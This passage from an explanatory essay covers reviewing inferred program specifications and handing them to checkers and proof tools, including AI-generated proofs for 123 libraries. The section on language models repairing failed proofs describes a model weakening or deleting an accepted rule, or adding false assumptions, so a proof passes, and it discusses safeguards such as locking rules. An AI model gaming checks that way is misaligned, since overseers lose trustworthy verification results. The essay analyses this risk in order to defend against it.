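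The models are old, and newer ones have less room to improve on such short problems. For the two stronger models, most of the gain came from the first question, which suggests that a reviewer with little time should answer one well-chosen question about each of many functions. Some of the gain may not come from the answers, because TiCoder also ranks programs by how many of the model's tests they pass.

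### Using cases to choose between rules

The same method could choose between rules, although the experiment did not test this. Software would look for a case that some candidate rules accept and others reject, then ask a person whether the output is right. Two questions are enough for the three rules about `common`:

| Question | Right answer | Membership rule | Counting rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
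| Is `[1]` right for `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`? | Yes | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Is `[]` right for `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`? | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The first answer eliminates the counting rule, and after the second, only the exact rule fits both answers. The membership rule is still true, so a reviewer could keep it as a partial specification if nobody had proposed the exact rule.

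### People also misjudge cases

Other evidence suggests that questions about cases can be hard. In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2017), 54 graduate students judged tests for two open-source C# projects, one for Bitcoin transactions and one for numerical mathematics. The researchers had put three faults into each project. Microsoft's IntelliTest tool then generated tests and recorded whatever the code returned as the expected output, so some tests treated faulty behaviour as correct.

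Each of the 54 students judged 15 tests, using the comments in the code as the specification. They could run and debug the code, but all the tests passed, so they could not tell from a pass whether a test's expected output was right. The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that recorded a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two students judged every test correctly.

The students took about two minutes per test on average, almost as long as Kaufman and Murali's programmers took for a general rule. So a question about a specific case is not always quick to answer, especially if the reviewer has to work out how several parts of a project interact. Honfi and Micskei also cite an experiment by Pastore and colleagues, in which people recruited online could find faults in tests by reading the documentation but got several harder cases wrong.

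Reviewer errors are especially harmful in TiCoder because one wrong answer makes it discard every correct program. If a person answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five of five answers right is 59%. At 75%, the chance is 24%. Asking more questions can therefore make the result worse. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about. Software could also keep the discarded candidates and ask again when later answers conflict with earlier ones.

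### Rules that nobody proposed

Choosing questions well cannot help if the right rule is not among the candidates. Kamba and colleagues evaluated SPECA using a contest in which judges had confirmed 15 problems in the Ethereum software. SPECA found 8 of them using rules it generated itself, and all 15 after experts added 7 more rules.

Some of the experts' rules were about cryptography, including how to handle special values that pass the usual checks but break a mathematical assumption. The rest covered how the network's software should behave over time, such as which data each computer must keep and what it must refresh when the network moves to a new protocol version. Writing the rules required knowing the mathematics or comparing several specification documents.

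This is good evidence about the kinds of rule that the model missed, but weaker evidence about how much experts would add elsewhere. The researchers ran the experiment after the contest, when the problems were already public, and they do not say whether the experts wrote their rules without knowing the answers. The experts wrote seven new rules for the seven missing problems, as one would expect if they did know. An expert's rule can still be well worth the effort, because SPECA can apply it to all ten pieces of software.

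Reviewers may also need to change rules they have already accepted. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people set criteria for judging a language model's outputs. People changed their criteria while grading, so some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen. This fits Castillo-Effen's view that formalising a requirement partly means designing it. A reviewer's standard may therefore change between the first answers and the last, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily correct a mistake, and a tool should let people go back to earlier answers.

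### A procedure for a review session

The steps below combine these methods. Some steps have been tried with people and others are only inferences. None of the studies tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run automatic screens, using examples that people trust. | Tested on software | Screens remove many spurious candidates, but also some true ones. |
| 2. Before showing any candidates, ask the reviewer to write down the rules they expect. | Inferred | Experts supplied rules that SPECA had missed. Staats and colleagues had students write rules first, but did not measure the effect. |
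| 3. Group repeats and similar examples, and ask about stronger rules before the weaker ones they imply. | Partly tested | Cable reduced the number of decisions about traces. The order of questions is an inference from logic. |
| 4. Ask about a case on which the candidates disagree, and let the reviewer skip it. | Tested for programs, inferred for rules | TiCoder's questions helped 15 people choose between programs. The option to skip is a recommendation from that study. |
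| 5. Before the reviewer accepts a rule, ask for a correct output that it might reject and a wrong one that it might accept. | Inferred | Hurley and colleagues did not test this, because only people who already doubted a rule had to look for a failure. |
| 6. Take a break after about ten questions. | Weak evidence | Participants in Kaufman and Murali's pilot began to lose attention after ten. |
| 7. At the end, return to the earliest answers and let the reviewer revise them or add rules. | Inferred | People using EvalGen changed their criteria as they graded. |

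## Passing accepted rules to automated checkers

Once a reviewer has accepted a rule, software can compare the system with it. Suppose the reviewer has accepted the exact rule for `common`, `ret == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`, and a programmer then rewrites the function so that it collects the shared values in a list instead of a set. For the lists `[1, 1]` and `[1]`, the new version returns `[1, 1]` instead of `[1]`. Three kinds of check could catch this bug, under different conditions:

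| Check | When it catches the bug | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | When a test repeats a shared value in the first list | The rule holds for the inputs tested |
| Runtime monitor | When a user supplies such a list, by which time the function has already gone wrong | The rule has held on every run so far |
| Proof | Before anyone runs the function, because the proof fails | The rule holds for every input that the precondition allows |

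A proof is only as reliable as the proof tool's model of the program. ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs from around 2000, assumes that every loop runs at most once. A checker with that assumption could pass a Java version of the faulty function, because the second 1 enters the list only on the loop's second pass. A proof also usually doesn't cover the software the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random testing of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which Lean programs need to run.

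None of the three checks can establish that the rule is the one people want. In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst acknowledge this limit in their own method, which combined Daikon with ESC/Java. They write that no checker can assess how well a specification reflects the programmer's intent.

### How Houdini works

ESC/Java needs annotations, which are preconditions, postconditions and invariants written into the code. Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino built Houdini to supply some of them automatically. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, describe its procedure:

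1. Guess a large number of candidates by comparing the program's variables with each other and with constants such as −1, 0, 1 and null. Many of the guesses contradict one another.
2. Insert all the candidates into the program as though they were true.
3. Run the checker and remove every candidate that it cannot prove.
4. Repeat step 3 with the remaining candidates until the checker proves them all.

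For example, this class keeps track of an account. It is in Python to match the earlier examples:

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self.deposits = 0
        self.balance = 0

    def deposit(self, amount):
        self.deposits = self.deposits + 1
        self.balance = self.balance + amount
```

Elsewhere in the program, somebody has charged a fee by calling `deposit(-5)`. Houdini starts with three candidates:

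| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount >= 0` at every call | Removed, because of `deposit(-5)` | | |
| `balance >= 0` before and after every deposit | Proved | Removed | |
| `deposits >= 0` before and after every deposit | Proved | Proved | Proved |

The rule about the balance passes the first round because the checker examines each function separately and assumes the other annotations hold. Adding a non-negative amount to a non-negative balance cannot give a negative result. In the second round, the checker can no longer assume anything about the amount, so the proof fails. The proof of the rule about the number of deposits does not depend on that assumption.

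Houdini can safely start with every candidate because a candidate that fails when the checker assumes all the others would also fail with fewer assumptions. It therefore ends with the largest set of candidates that the checker can prove together. But if the initial set omits a rule that some candidates depend on, Houdini removes those candidates even if they are true.

According to Houdini's creators, the checker proved over 30% of its guesses, and ESC/Java's warnings fell by a factor of two to five.

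Houdini cannot determine whether `deposit(-5)` is a bug or a legitimate way to charge a fee. If it is a bug, Houdini has discarded the rule that would have exposed it. If a person had already written `amount >= 0` in the code, Houdini would have kept that rule, because it removes only the rules it generated itself, and ESC/Java would have warned about the call.

### Daikon's rules and a proof tool

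Daikon can supply the candidate rules instead. Nimmer and Ernst inserted Daikon's rules into 11 Java programs and ran the ESC/Java checker on them. It proved 530 of the 554 rules (96%). The checker needed 55 more rules, which Daikon had not reported, to prove that the programs could never stop with a runtime error, so Daikon had found 91% of the rules required.

This is far better than the result from Arvan and colleagues, who found that 76% of the rules in Daikon's output were spurious, but the conditions were much easier. The largest program had about 1,000 lines of code, and most of the programs came from a textbook or a programming course. The researchers extended nearly all the test suites, or wrote new ones where none existed. They also ignored rules that ESC/Java's notation could not express, including many about lists, and counted a rule as correct if ESC/Java could prove that the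 rule held for the code.

In their user study, Nimmer and Ernst deliberately gave Daikon poor tests to make the conditions harder. With the smallest set of tests, only 37% of its rules for one class were correct. The 33 participants were experienced programmers, mostly graduate students, and none had used ESC/Java before. Each annotated two of three small classes (a stack, a queue, and a structure for tracking disjoint sets), with up to an hour for each. The goal was for ESC/Java to report no warnings on either the class or a program that used it.

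Some participants worked without help. Others had Houdini running in the background, in a version that the researchers had rebuilt from published descriptions, or started with Daikon's rules already in the code. Nobody finished the queue. For the other two classes, the results were:

| | No tool | Daikon or Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 33% | 69% |
| Share of the necessary annotations written | 76% | 95% |

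The difference in completion has a *p*-value of 0.07 and appears only when the queue is left out, so it is weak evidence that the tools help. But Daikon's many incorrect rules did no measurable harm. Participants who started with them took no longer than the others, and their final annotations were about as accurate. They also recorded more true properties, 1.47 times the minimum the proof required, compared with 1.26 times for the other participants. The groups were too small to rule out a modest harm, and about a third of the Daikon users complained about the number of rules.

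Most participants said that incorrect rules were easy to remove, but one rule about the disjoint-set class was not. The class stores its elements in trees, and in every test run, each parent happened to have a lower number than its child. The textbook's diagrams showed the same pattern. Some participants believed that this was always true and spent time trying to prove it.

### Why the checker made such a difference

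The students in the experiment by Staats and colleagues, who misjudged many of Daikon's rules, had to think of counterexamples themselves. Participants who used ESC/Java got a warning when they kept a rule the tool could not prove, and could then try again.

The tasks also differed. Staats and colleagues asked participants to judge every rule, whereas Nimmer and Ernst asked for a proof. Nimmer and Ernst's participants could delete a true rule without consequence unless the proof needed it, but they could not finish the proof while they kept a false rule. Their experiment did not measure how often participants would have misjudged rules without the checker.

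ESC/Java helped only with checking whether a rule matched the code, so the good results do not apply to reviewers who must decide whether a rule is what people want.

The checker was also less helpful when it failed to prove a true rule, because participants then had to work out what else to add. Many asked for the specific values that would cause an error.

### When a language model repairs failed proofs

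Houdini can only delete its guesses. A language model can read the checker's error message and rewrite anything it has permission to edit, then try again until the proof passes. Suppose people have accepted the rule that the account balance is never negative, and the proof fails because of `deposit(-5)`. The model could respond in several ways:

| Change | Result of the next check | Effect on the accepted rule |
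|---|---|---|
| Make `deposit` reject negative amounts | The proof passes | None |
| Add the precondition `amount >= 0` | The proof for `deposit` passes, but the checker warns about the call with −5 | None, and the caller now has to change |
| Require a non-negative balance only if no amount has been negative | The proof passes | It no longer covers the fee |
| Delete the rule | The proof passes | It is gone |

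The third change is the hardest to notice because the rule still mentions a non-negative balance and now comes with a valid proof. Requiring a model to make the proof pass does not favour the first change over the third. This may be why later repair rounds made GPT-5.5's specifications for faulty programs less faithful in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

One safeguard is to let the model edit only the annotations that help with the proof. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a linked list. People care about its precondition and postcondition, which require the list to have no cycles. To prove these, VeriFast, a proof tool for C, needs 34 more lines of annotations, including a loop invariant and a lemma about joining two parts of a list. VeriFast checks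 those lines too, so a mistake in them can make the proof fail but cannot make a false postcondition pass.

Fan and colleagues asked models to supply the missing annotations for 303 C functions. VeriFast could verify 31.4% of the results. The models preserved the intended meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases and the behaviour of the code in 91%. The remaining cases are a reason to lock both the conditions and the code, particularly since each model answered only once, without repeated failures that might lead it to change them. Some of the changed conditions may be translation errors, though, because one version of the task described the functions only in ordinary language.

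Even when the accepted rules are locked, a model could get around them by adding assumptions if the checker accepts those without proof, as ESC/Java does. With a false assumption, the model could prove anything. Axiom, a startup that used an AI agent to verify parts of a cryptographic system, runs a separate program to check the integrity of the theorems, so that the agent cannot succeed by tampering with what it has to prove.

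### Whether to review before or after the check

Running the checker before human review spares reviewers from reading rules that the code contradicts. The share of rules removed depends on the candidates. For the 11 programs with good tests, ESC/Java would have removed 4% of Daikon's rules. For the queue with the poorest tests, a perfect checker would have removed 63%.

However, the check also removes correct rules that a bug contradicts, as Houdini did with the account. The remaining rules describe the code, including its bugs, so some may be misled specifications. Reviewers may also trust a rule more because it comes with a proof. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, similarly warn that using AI to automate specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

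Reviewing first takes more of people's time, and they will accept some rules that are false. But an accepted rule then gives the checker something definite to look for. Anthropic tested how much this helps by giving its Claude Mythos 5 model the code for 21 known bugs, each of which violated a rule of the program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found these numbers of bugs:

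| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |

The researchers knew which rule each bug violated, so the rules directly targeted the bugs. A reviewer who accepts rules for a new program doesn't know which rules its bugs violate, so the benefit would be smaller.

People can also review only the rules that fail. Maaz and colleagues did this in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, validating the bugs their agent reported before passing them on to developers. People then spend their time on cases where the code and the rule disagree, but nobody checks the rules that pass, even weak ones.

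One way to combine these approaches is to run the checker first, without deleting any rules, and have reviewers start with the rules it refuted. When a refutation includes specific values, reviewers can judge a concrete case, such as whether `deposit` should accept −5. They would then read the rules that passed, and the software would lock the accepted ones before the final proof. This requires an extra run of the checker and gives reviewers a longer list to read. None of these studies compared the orders directly.

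Some projects avoid reviewing each rule separately. Theorem's *lf-lean* translates from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. People define once how to generate specifications for this whole type of task, and software then generates one for each translation. This suits tasks that share one standard of correctness, but a mistake in the generator would affect every specification it produces.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

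In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project.

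Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, so it did not have to guess what the libraries were for. These tests are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), reports that Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not lead to crashes under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs against the specifications. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one is around 600,000 lines long.

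Whoever wrote the fuzz tests therefore largely chose the properties. Claude wrote the formal versions, and РБК-Украина does not name anyone who reviewed them. Review matters because Rocq cannot detect a mistranslation. If Claude had written a specification that covered fewer inputs than the original test, a proof of it would still have been valid.

The risk is smaller here than for most specifications, since almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash. But a library can return wrong answers without crashing. To check other behaviour, somebody must first specify how the application should behave, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*.

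Within those limits, the proofs covered much more than testing did. One bug in an image decoder had escaped the tests for years and appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. When a proof failed because of a bug, Claude repaired the code and proved the new version. The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a model of Linux.

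### Explicit specifications and overconfidence

Writing rules down may also change how much people trust the code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write a Python function with ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half worked on a function that suggests meeting times, and the rest on one that checks whether limited resources can meet a set of requests. The task descriptions left many details open.

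One group went straight to prompting. A second group first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a longer template that also covered invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. Everyone wrote at least five tests, confirmed that their code passed them, and predicted how it would do on 33 hidden tests.

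| Group | Hidden tests failed, on average | Predicted pass rate minus actual |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 21.5 | +23 points |
| Short template | 19.7 | +6 points |
| Full template | 11.4 | −22 points |

The first group's code passed its authors' tests but failed almost two thirds of the hidden ones. People are unlikely to write a test for a requirement they have not thought of.

Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit specifications improved people's calibration. The full template clearly removed the overconfidence but replaced it with almost equal underconfidence. The group using the short template made the most accurate predictions on average. Underconfidence is probably the safer error, because it leads people to check code that is already right. The drop in failures was large, but it was not significant in a model that adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons. The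 hidden tests also targeted the kinds of requirement that the full template asked about.

These participants wrote their own specifications. It is unknown whether accepting a model's rules would make people equally cautious, because a reviewer can accept a list of edge cases without thinking through any of them.

### When the code or the requirement changes

If only the code changes, the accepted rules still apply, and software can repeat the tests or the proof without another review. Tests usually stay the same, but proofs often need updating because they follow the structure of the code. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a cryptographic library written in C that has two separate proofs, one that its method is secure and another that the C code follows the specification. A change to the code may require updating only the second proof, while a change to the specification may require updating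 both.

A proof can stop working even when the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for memory operations that a proof tool had verified seven years earlier. A newer version of the tool could no longer complete the proof because it searched differently. Ochem, who works for AdaCore, a company that sells such tools, estimated the repair at several days' work and gave it to an AI agent. This task suits a repair loop because the code and the rules can both stay locked.

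*libshrincs* argues that no cryptographic library in production should need one particular company's model to maintain its proofs, but had not yet tested whether openly available models could do the work.

A new requirement calls for another review. Onagh and Nayebi later told the participants with the meeting task that no meeting could start after 15:00 on a Friday. Suppose people had previously accepted two rules for the function:

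- Every suggested time is free.
- The function suggests every free time within working hours.

The first rule is still right, but the second is now wrong because it requires the function to suggest free times on Friday afternoons. More complete rules catch more bugs, but they are more likely to need revision when the requirement changes. If a programmer updates the code and forgets to update the second rule, the proof will fail, and an agent told to make it pass might remove the new restriction.

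Onagh and Nayebi counted the hidden tests that the code passed before the change and failed after it. Two of the 24 submissions with no template lost tests this way, as did two of the 24 with the short template and four of the 24 with the full template. The affected submissions lost between four and five tests each with the short template, and about one each with the full template or no template. Onagh and Nayebi report that explicit specifications reduced the loss per affected submission, but this is true only when the full template is compared with the short one. Eight affected submissions are too few to establish a pattern.

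If the programmer also forgets to update the code, both proofs will still pass, because the old code satisfies the old rules. Somebody has to notice that the requirement has changed and reopen the rule.
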